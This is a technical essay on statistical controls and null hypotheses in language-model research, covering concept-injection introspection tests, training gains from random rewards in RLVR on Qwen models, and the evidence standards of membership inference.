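Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) started this line of work with tests on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over 100 other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. While adding the vector to the model's activations, he asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Another Claude model graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently and said yes before naming the right concept.

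Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an inserted vector, the production models never claimed to detect a thought.

The trials without a vector are a negative control, meaning they follow the same procedure but the claimed effect cannot be present. They test the null hypothesis that the vector makes no difference to the answer. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so a 20% success rate is about 10 successes. If the vector made no difference, the probability that all 10 would fall among the 50 trials with a vector, rather than the 100 without, would be about 1 in 110,000. Even if he had chosen the best of a hundred combinations, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value would be below 0.001.

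Few people would have defended the null hypothesis that inserting a vector has no effect on whether the model reports noticing a concept, since adding vectors to activations is an established way of changing what a model writes. The more serious rival explanation is that the vector makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Trials without a vector can't test this, because they remove both the possible bias and the concept the model might notice.

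Requiring the model to name the right concept doesn't remove the problem either. A vector for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread", so if the vector pushed the model into saying yes, the model would often name the right concept too. Many later studies therefore score detection separately from naming.

An evaluator needs to make the same insertion and then ask a question with a known answer. Lindsey did this with 20 questions whose answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it is a human. Inserting the vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often. He also tested whether the model claims a detection only so that it can mention bread. He invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected the insertion in 18% of 50 trials.

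A count of "yes" answers can be weak evidence that a model noticed an insertion. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 the looser question of whether it was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a vector raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But the replies in only 2 of the 50 trials suggested that the model had noticed the insertion.

### The same shift on questions about breathing underwater

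Lindsey's control counted answers, and such counts can miss a large shift, as flip rates do in tests for demographic bias. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used a finer measure on Llama 3.1 8B. Before a model writes a token, it gives each possible token a score, called a logit. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one token against the other:

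$$L = \text{logit(yes)} - \text{logit(no)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

Hahami and colleagues inserted a vector while the model read a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without a vector, L, the log odds of "yes", was −3.96, or odds of about 1 to 52. The strongest insertion at the earliest layer raised L by 3.19 on average, to −0.77, which still favours "no". But the researchers scored each trial by its change from the baseline, and on that measure the model's accuracy was 97.3%, with 50% expected by chance.

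They then made the same insertions and asked factual questions whose answer is no. The insertion that had added 3.19 to L on the detection question added 3.22 on these. The quantity that matters is the difference between the two shifts, which they call the net signal:

$$\text{net signal} = (L_{\text{vector}} - L_{\text{none}})_{\text{detection}} - (L_{\text{vector}} - L_{\text{none}})_{\text{factual}}$$

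Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the mean net signal was −0.01 ± 0.03 logits, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The table gives averages over the five strengths.

| Layer of insertion | Shift on the detection question | Shift on the factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

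Together, the correlation close to 1 and the mean difference near zero mean that the shifts were almost equal at every setting, so this test gives no sign that the model noticed anything. Both figures are needed, because the correlation would also be close to 1 if answers to the detection question always shifted twice as far as answers to the others, and a mean difference near zero could result from large differences that cancel out. "Yes-bias" is not quite the right name for the effect, because from layer 8 onwards the vectors made "yes" less likely on both kinds of question.

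These very different questions shifted by the same amount, to within a few hundredths of a logit. That is a closer match than a general bias would suggest, since it could easily have shifted them by somewhat different amounts. The code is public, and an independent rerun would be worthwhile.

### Opposite conclusions from the same statistics

A few months later, three of the same researchers, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), reported nearly identical figures in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, with a correlation of 0.999 and a mean of −0.006 ± 0.033, which rounds to the earlier result. In the main text, they again use the figures to argue that yes-or-no detection questions are unreliable in small models. But in an appendix they conclude the opposite, that the model's "yes" reflects sensitivity to the insertion and not a general bias.

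The figures support the main text. A model that noticed insertions and had no bias would show a large shift on the detection question and almost none on the control, so the net signal would be large. The two shifts would also have little reason to rise and fall together. A shared bias would explain both the correlation of 0.999 and the mean difference of zero.

The appendix reaches its conclusion by treating −0.006 as the signal on the control question alone, rather than as the difference between the two questions. Its only control question is whether the model believes that 1 + 1 = 3, and it defines the signal as log P(yes) − log P(no). By that definition, a value near zero would mean that the model was about as likely to answer yes as no. If the figure is a change from the baseline, it is hard to reconcile with the earlier shift of 3.22 logits at strength 5, since the appendix describes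 strengths of up to 250. The appendix also lists different layers from the main text. It looks as if someone attached the first experiment's statistics to a description of another experiment.

### Asking where instead of whether

A bias towards "yes" can't help a model choose between numbered sentences. In a second experiment, Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, inserted a vector into one, and had the model complete a reply with that sentence's number. At the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength, Llama was right 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In a third experiment, they inserted the vector into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. They moved the insertion through every position, so a preference for certain numbers can't explain these results.

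The ability depends heavily on the settings. In Hahami and colleagues' fine-tuning paper, the same model averaged 16.8% at finding the sentence and a below-chance 44.1% at comparing strengths over all the layers and strengths tested.

The localisation test rules out both random choice and a yes-bias, but an inserted vector may simply make a sentence stand out, so that the model would favour that sentence's number whatever the question. Hahami and colleagues found something close to this in attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. After an insertion at layer 2, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the altered sentence. They conclude that the model uses general-purpose mechanisms rather than a specialised circuit for introspection. An evaluator could test this by making the same insertions and asking which sentence mentions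 a musician, or which is the most pleasant. If the model also favours the altered sentence on those questions, its localisation score should be compared with a baseline well above 10%.

### Controls that hardly move

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers inserted a vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about the insertion, so the model had to rely on traces left in its stored computations. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might introspect, the insertion raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability went from 0.2% to 0.3%.

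The null hypothesis here is that the vector affects every question alike, which is the same null that Hahami and colleagues failed to reject. On factual and self-description questions with a clear answer, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is not decisive evidence against the null, because a large shift in logits may barely change the probability when a model is almost certain of its answer. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% takes about 4.4 logits (treating each average as if it came from a single prompt). The table applies the same shift to the other questions. The starting values for the clear questions are illustrative, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues give them only as about 0% and 100%.

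| Kind of question | Probability of "yes" without a vector | Rise expected from +4.4 logits | Largest change observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 0.8% | 39 points | 39.1 points |
| Answer is clearly no (16) | 0.001% | 0.08 points | under 0.2 points |
| Answer is clearly yes (8) | 99.999% | under 0.001 points | under 0.2 points |
| No clear answer (6) | about 50% | 49 points | 8.0 points |

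The clear questions can't distinguish a bias of 4.4 logits from no bias. The six ambiguous ones, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are much more useful, because a general bias of that size should have moved them by nearly 50 points if the model was undecided about each. They moved by 8 at most. A uniform push towards "yes" is therefore a poor explanation for this model, although six questions is a small sample, and an average of 50% could include some on which the model had a firm opinion.

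Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model four confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The correct answer to each is no, but the model answers them unreliably. Its answers to these questions shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several of the prompts they shifted more than its answer to the introspection question. The vector may therefore shift any answer the model is unsure of. For the prompts where the confusing questions shifted more, the introspection result is no evidence that the model noticed the inserted concept. The comparison is rough, though, because one of the four questions, whether the model can remember previous conversations, is also about the model itself.

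Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors produced almost no shift towards "yes", so a disturbance of that size is not enough to cause the shift. The researchers also asked the model to choose the inserted concept from a numbered list of nine, reordered each time. With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model answered with a digit, so a tendency to write the concept's name can't explain this result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the result may show only that the inserted concept persists in the model, not that the model recognises an intervention. With the prompt that gave the most information, the model detected insertions no better than chance.

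They also ran an exploratory test in which they inserted a vector that captured the difference between the ordinary model and a version that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Answers to the introspection question shifted by 2.0 points on average, but answers to the ambiguous controls shifted by 16.6. They therefore did not claim detection, as they might have done without the controls.

Trials without a vector are still necessary because changes to the prompt can cause false positives. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped Qwen raised the false positive rate to 97%.

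### A single direction for "yes"

The vector for one concept might happen to point partly towards "yes" while another points away from it, which would explain why models detect some concepts much more often than others. Macar, Yang and colleagues tested this null hypothesis in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. Lindsey co-authored the paper, so it is not independent of the original study.

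They first found the direction that best separated the average of the readily detected concepts from the average of the rest. Then they replaced the part of each vector along this direction with the corresponding part from a concept in the other group. Detection of the readily detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they instead kept that part and replaced everything else, detection fell to 44.4%, which suggests that detection also depends on the rest of the vector.

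They also subtracted one concept's vector from another's and inserted both the result and its opposite. If detection depended only on how far a vector pushed the model along a single direction towards "yes", at most one of the two opposite vectors should produce a detection. Both did for 23.3% of pairs of readily detected concepts.

These results rule out a simple linear bias, but the mechanism the study proposes could still produce a nonlinear one. Macar and colleagues traced detection to features in the layers just after the insertion, which respond to disturbances in many directions. These features suppress later ones that would otherwise produce a default answer of "no". If the later features produce that default only for questions about the model's own state, the mechanism can reasonably be described as noticing. If they also produce it for other questions, any disturbance would make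 the model less likely to answer "no" to those too, and the result would again be a bias.

The study also shows why the rate of "yes" answers on trials with a vector needs to be compared with the rate on trials without one. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, Gemma answered yes on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with a vector, for most vector strengths, and on 42.3% of trials without one. After post-training, the false positive rate was zero on several different prompts, while the detection rate remained well above zero.

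### Other questions in the same setting

A factual question about breathing underwater has a different answer from the detection question, and it also doesn't mention researchers who inject thoughts. A vector might make "yes" more likely only in that unusual setting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked for this narrower bias in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

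The models showed little sign of a general bias toward "yes" on plain factual questions. A second test used their provisional answers, read from intermediate layers in trials where the final answer was "no". On the detection question, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher with a vector than without one. On factual questions, the vectors lowered the odds of "yes". This is better evidence against a general bias than a count of final answers.

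Lederman and Mahowald did find the narrower bias when they kept the description of the experiment but asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers, the model answered "yes" as often as when asked about itself. They attribute the answers at those layers to the prompt rather than to introspection. An earlier version of their paper interpreted this control differently, and they now call that analysis incomplete.

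They then focused on layers and strengths at which "yes" answers to the question about another model were rare. At one such setting, Qwen still claimed in 29% of replies to feel that it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the ordinary detection question. The hands and cow questions are a fair test at that setting because the researchers didn't use them to choose it. The advantage over the question about another model is less convincing there because the researchers selected settings that showed such an advantage.

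These larger models seem to show more than a yes-bias at some layers, but not at every layer. Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer. Its control had no false positives in 30 trials, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as 9.5%. False positives could therefore explain the lowest detection rates, but not the highest.

What remains carries little information about the inserted concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses that named a specific concept, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that correct names come mostly from the vector's ordinary effect on what the models write.

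### A null for the explanations that remain

The remaining explanations have in common that the detection question is only one of many questions on which the vector raises "yes". A null built on this idea needs a reference distribution of shifts, much as the paraphrase baseline gives one for a change of gender. The evaluator would write m control questions whose answer is no. They should keep the description of the experiment, and without a vector the model should be about as unsure of them as of the detection question. She would measure every shift in logits and see where the detection question ranks:

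$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of control questions that shift at least as much}}{1 + m}$$

With only four questions, like the confusing ones in the Qwen experiment, p can't fall below 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 questions. Running thousands more trials on the same four would not help, just as adding questions about the same few passages does little to improve a reading test. As when reporting the best of several prompts, the evaluator should choose the settings on one set of concepts and report the result on another, or apply the same selection to the controls.

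The role of a random vector in these tests depends on what the researcher claims. It is a negative control for the claim that the model recognises concepts, since it represents nothing in particular. But it is still interference, so a model that notices interference of any kind should report it. Lindsey's random vectors produced detections in only 9 of 100 trials, even though he made them as large as concept vectors at four times the usual strength. This is some evidence against the model having a general ability to detect interference, although random directions may have less effect on later layers.

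A last group of controls would change the prompt instead of the activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), who found that models that pass the detection test could not reliably tell an insertion from a matching change to their input. A model may therefore be reacting to something odd in the conversation, whatever its source. An evaluator could add trials with no vector in which the word "bread" appears out of place in the text, and ask the model which kind of trial it is in. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, the evaluator can still claim that it detects anomalies, but not that it knows its activations were altered.

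## Training gains that also appear when the reward is random

Developers also draw conclusions from how training changes a model's score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a numerical answer. It writes several solutions to each problem. The program gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not, and the training algorithm makes the solutions with higher rewards more likely. If the model then scores higher on a benchmark, researchers usually infer that it learned something from the reward.

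The null hypothesis behind this inference is that training with an uninformative reward leaves the score unchanged. It depends on two auxiliary assumptions: that the training procedure has no effect of its own when the reward carries no information, and that the score before training fairly reflects what the model could already do. In 2025, researchers found evidence against both assumptions for the Qwen models that dominate this field.

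### Rewards decided by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | A solution earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common one | 27.1 |
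| Incorrect | its answer matches the untrained model's most common one, on problems where that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from the correct reward. Sampling error on 500 questions is about three points, too small to explain that gain. The incorrect reward is a less clean control than the random one because it carries some information. The researchers point out that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a solution had to contain a readable answer to match them.

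The gains were smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a maths competition, the random reward added 10.2 points and the correct one 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three points.

Shao, Li and colleagues then tried eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen models gained from most of the rewards, but the Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. The null hypothesis that a random reward produces no gain was roughly right for some models and off by 20 points for another. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could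 easily credit it with a gain that a random reward would also have produced. The team also re-tested two published training methods, one using majority votes and the other a single training problem, and found that both worked well on Qwen but often failed on other models.

A similar effect can occur without training. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B received reward messages in its prompt. Even spurious messages raised its accuracy above the plain baseline, though less than the method's normal rewards did.

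### How a random reward can move a score

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that a random reward gives a model no information about which answers are right. If two training runs have the same coin tosses and the same random draws but different answer keys, they stay identical at every step, because training never uses the key. The proof doesn't rule out a change in score, since training can change a model without giving it any information about the answers.

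Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. It raises the probability of tokens in above-average solutions and lowers the probability of tokens in below-average ones. With random rewards, these effects cancel out on average. But GRPO also has a clipping rule that stops a single update from going too far. With a typical limit of 0.2, the algorithm ignores further increases once a token's new probability exceeds 1.2 times its old one, and further decreases once it falls below 0.8 times the old one. Beyond either limit, only changes back toward the old probability take effect.

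*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through how these limits affect a token that already has a probability of 0.85. Its probability can't exceed 1, so w can't exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18, which is below the upper limit of 1.2. But w can still fall below the lower limit, where only updates that raise the token's probability count. On balance, the token becomes more likely. The same applies to any token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 83%, so a random reward can strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

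Experiments support part of this account. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on two actions with equal average rewards, and it shifted the model towards whichever action was more likely at the start. A simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, did not. When Shao, Li and colleagues switched off clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved Qwen's scores, although scores still rose by chance in some runs. But Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that making a model's outputs more predictable, as clipping does here, is not enough to raise its score, and that the behaviour it favours must also be a good one.

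For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such behaviour is writing Python code in its solutions, even though it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, whichever spurious reward it received. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models. Code is probably not the whole explanation, because an incorrect reward that also penalised Python raised the MATH-500 score as much as the incorrect reward without the penalty.

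### Leaked problems or prior competence

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Qwen's gain to contamination, meaning that its training data already included the benchmark's problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On this view, the random reward makes the model more likely to produce answers it has memorised.

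They tested this with arithmetic expressions that a program generated at random, so the model could not have seen them. They trained Qwen on 700 expressions at a time, with either five or ten steps of calculation each, and tested it on 300 others. Few answers would be exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for an answer a close to the true value b:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

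where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With this reward, the model improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training and at most marginal gains, which faded as the problems went from five steps to ten. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the new problems were of an unfamiliar kind as well as unseen. The researchers estimate that a typical token in a ten-step calculation has a probability of about 50%, well below the 83% at which clipping starts to favour it. If clipping produces the gains, we should therefore expect little gain on these problems even from a model that was good at other kinds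 of maths it had never seen.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that prior competence is enough. They measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They looked for tasks on which a model had a high pass@k but could not complete the text of the problems. Two sets of rule-following puzzles, Operation and Counterfactual, met both conditions. The table compares them with MATH-500 and BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

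| Model and task | Sign of contamination | Prior competence | Score before | Gain, correct reward | Gain, random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | yes | high | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | no | high | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | no | high | 17.2 | +62.4 | +13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | no | low | 45.2 | +17.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | no | low | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 |
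| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | no | high | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 |

The Operation results are strong evidence that random rewards can produce gains without contamination. They helped both models there, including Llama, which had got worse with random rewards on MATH-500. A related study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), also found that results depended on the combination of model and task. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science when up to 70% of the training labels were wrong, but on graph problems they did worse once half the labels were wrong.

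Prior competence has limits as an explanation for these gains. A model with a high pass@k and a low ordinary score already produces some right answers, so its score can rise without it learning anything new, but this describes the gain more than it explains it. Prior competence also fails to predict some results in the same paper, such as Qwen's 8.7-point gain from random rewards on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Qwen started at 1.5% on these puzzles, and the researchers classed them as a low-competence task.

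Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the right answers to MATH-500 but lower probability to the full text, including the questions. This did not happen in Llama or OLMo, or on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark with no sign of contamination. The researchers also copied activations from a trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the right answers. They identified layers 18 to 20 as where the model retrieves a memorised answer. Scaling certain neurons there strengthened or weakened the effect.

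Yan and colleagues assume part of their conclusion when they treat every question that was wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. Some of these questions may have improved because the model used more code or formatted its answer better. Results on their control, LiveMathBench, suggest this. The score rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

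Mao and colleagues generated school-style word problems to avoid leaked ones. They trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B (versions saved during its original training), with four to eight runs per reward.

| Checkpoint | Mean gain, correct reward | Mean gain, random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Early (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | +79.5 | +4.3 |
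| 5 billion tokens into the next stage | large | +26.8 |

At the last of these checkpoints, the score before training was 13.5%. Four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The mean gain across all eight was 26.8 points, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Across the twelve checkpoints that the researchers tested in this later stage, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

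They also trained two checkpoints on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the solutions, it gained 13.7 points on average across 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both checkpoints received the same wrong solutions, this is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation that stronger models do better because they write fewer wrong solutions that can be rewarded by chance.

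Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to probe what a model could do with further training but doesn't yet do reliably. They accept that the change may be superficial, such as choosing among answers more dependably. Their experiments and the Operation results show that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains. It may still account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, where the model has both prior competence and prior exposure. No experiment so far has measured how much of that gain is due to each.

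### A starting score that was too low

The second assumption, that the score before training is fair, drew less attention at first. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's starting score with Qwen's official figures or a standardised evaluation, and found that most of the starting scores were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation. The likely causes were ordinary details such as the prompt, the sampling temperature and the program that extracts the final answer.

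Their figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was 64.3%, about 15 points above the 49.4% that Shao, Li and colleagues had measured. Other teams' scores for the same untrained model varied widely.

| How the untrained model was prompted | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% |
| Simple prompt, standardised evaluation | 64.3% |
| Told to begin with Python | 64.4% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | about 69% |
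| One worked example | 75.4% |

The placeholder result comes from the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which reports a 19.4-point gain from the filler text designers use on empty pages. The worked example comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), one of the seven papers. Both scores are close to or above the 70.8% that Qwen reached with random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard format for a conversation, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. They concluded that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

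Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the models, and a reader objected that a better evaluation might add 15 points to the trained model's score as well, leaving the gain intact. They agreed that all the models should ideally go through the same evaluation, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They also acknowledged that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model without examples in its prompt to an untrained model with them, but said that training which improves reasoning ought to beat a change of prompt that requires no training. The single-example paper's method passes this test, as its trained model scored higher than the untrained one with a worked example.

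### Splitting a gain of 29 points

The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B can be combined. With correct rewards, its score rose from 49.4% to 78.5%. Using 64.3% as the better starting score and 70.8% as the score after random rewards, the gain of 29.1 points splits as follows:

$$29.1 = \underbrace{(64.3-49.4)}_{14.9} + \underbrace{(70.8-64.3)}_{6.5} + \underbrace{(78.5-70.8)}_{7.7}$$

On this reading, about half the gain comes from correcting an understated starting score, 6.5 points come from training with a random reward, and 7.7 points come from the information in the correct reward. These parts would add up to the total gain even if the reading were wrong, so each needs its own justification.

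The 14.9 points are a correction only if the better evaluation would not have helped the trained model. Let S₀ and S_C be the scores before and after training in the original evaluation, and S₀′ and S_C′ the same scores in the better one. The amount by which the original evaluation exaggerates the gain is

$$(S_C - S_0) - (S_C' - S_0') = (S_0' - S_0) - (S_C' - S_C)$$

If the better evaluation adds nothing to the trained model's score, the real gain is 14.2 points. If it adds 5 points, the gain is 19.2, and if it adds the full 14.9, the original 29.1 was right. The 6.5 points have the same weakness, because they come from comparing scores from two different evaluations. With the worked example's 75.4% as the starting score, random rewards would appear to have lowered the model's score by 4.6 points. To settle this, someone would have to evaluate the untrained model and both trained ones with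 the same well-chosen prompt.

The 7.7-point difference is between two models that began as the same model and went through the same evaluation, so it estimates how much correct rewards added over random ones, whatever the starting score. This requires the two training runs to match in everything else, including the problems, the number of steps and how the researcher chose when to stop. Even then, 7.7 points is not necessarily the amount the model learned from the reward. Both kinds of training may fix the same formatting errors, and correct rewards might have fixed them for a different reason. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code first rose and then fell as it got better at solving problems in words, which suggests that this training did not simply add something to the effects of random rewards.

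Subtracting the change under random rewards from the change under correct rewards can also give a number larger than the improvement from correct rewards. On BBH, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 17.5 points and random rewards lowered it by 12.5. The 30-point difference describes how much the information in the reward mattered, but someone deciding whether to use the trained model would care about the 17.5-point gain.

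The comparison needs several runs with each reward, because one training run is one observation however many questions the benchmark has. The choice of questions alone gives the 7.7-point difference a standard error of about 1.9 points, assuming the two models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5. If scores from repeated runs with the same reward also had a standard deviation of 3 points, one run of each would give a total standard error of about 4.7 points and a p-value of about 0.10. Five runs of each would lower the standard error to 2.7 points and the p-value to about 0.005. At the OLMo checkpoint where half the random-reward runs gained more than 45 points and the rest hardly changed on average, a single control run would be almost useless.

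## Statistical proof that a model was trained on a given text

The explanation for Qwen's gains from random rewards depended partly on whether it had already seen MATH-500. Copyright owners also ask, sometimes in court, whether a model was trained on their articles and books. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer the answer from the model's behaviour. Researchers call this membership inference. A text in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member.

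The usual evidence is an unusually low loss. A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a model f and a text x of n tokens,

$$\ell(f,x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P_f(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model's loss on a text is lower when it gives the text's tokens higher probabilities. The loss is 2.3 if every token gets a probability of 10%, and 0.69 if every token gets 50%. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a text with a low loss may be one of them, or it may just be easy to predict, like a press release full of stock phrases. Distinguishing the two requires a null hypothesis, which is the loss the same model would have on the text if the developer had trained it without that text.

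### A model that outsiders can't train

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this null makes most such evidence unsound. They define it with an imaginary coin toss. The developer has collected a data set D that includes x, and a fair coin decides whether to remove x before training. Under the null, the developer removed it. The text's owner picks a test statistic T, such as the loss, and a set S of values that count as evidence, such as all losses below some threshold. The false positive rate is then

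$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

In this formula, the text is fixed and the model varies, because training involves chance. Estimating the rate requires training many models without x and counting how many still have a low loss on it. Researchers can do this with their own small models. Outsiders can't do it with a commercial model because they know neither the data nor the exact training procedure, and even one more training run would be far too expensive.

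Many studies therefore estimate a different quantity. They take a set X of texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles written after its training, and count how many have a low loss under the one model that exists:

$$\Pr_{x' \in X}\big[\,T(f,x') \in S\,\big]$$

This estimate keeps the model fixed and varies the text. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how far it can be from the true false positive rate. Suppose that half of all models trained without x would have a loss of 0 on it, and the other half a loss of 1. On every other unseen text, all the models have a loss of 1. The owner accuses the developer if the loss on x is below 0.5. The true false positive rate is 1/2, because half of the models trained without x would have a loss below 0.5. But the estimate is 0, because no text in X has a low loss, and adding more texts would not change it.

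The example is extreme, but a milder version seems quite likely in practice. If x is unusually predictable, most models trained without it will have a low loss on it, and losses on less predictable texts provide little information about how low.

### Old articles and new ones

The comparison texts also often differ in kind from the texts being tested. WikiMIA, a popular test set for membership inference, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A method could separate the two groups by date alone, without detecting anything about what the model was trained on.

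In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) checked how much of the reported success such differences could explain. They built classifiers that never query the model, and these outperformed the best published method on all eight test sets. The table shows the percentage of members identified in five of them, at a false positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

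| Test set | Best method using the model | Classifier without the model | What gave the members away |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2% | 94.7% | words and dates |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% | format of the preface, such as links ending in .htm |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 5.9% | 10.6% | years of the cited papers |
| LAION-MI image captions | 2.5% | 8.9% | characters that translation software removes |
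| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% | words for topics of the moment |

The comparison slightly favours the classifiers that don't use the model, because most of them learned from labelled members and non-members. Their lead was also less than a percentage point on three of the eight sets. But the size of the lead matters less than the fact that they beat chance at all. A method should be compared with what can be achieved without the information it is supposed to use, just as a model's score should be compared with what it can get from the answer options alone. Some of the published methods may detect real traces of training, but we can't tell from their scores on these test sets.

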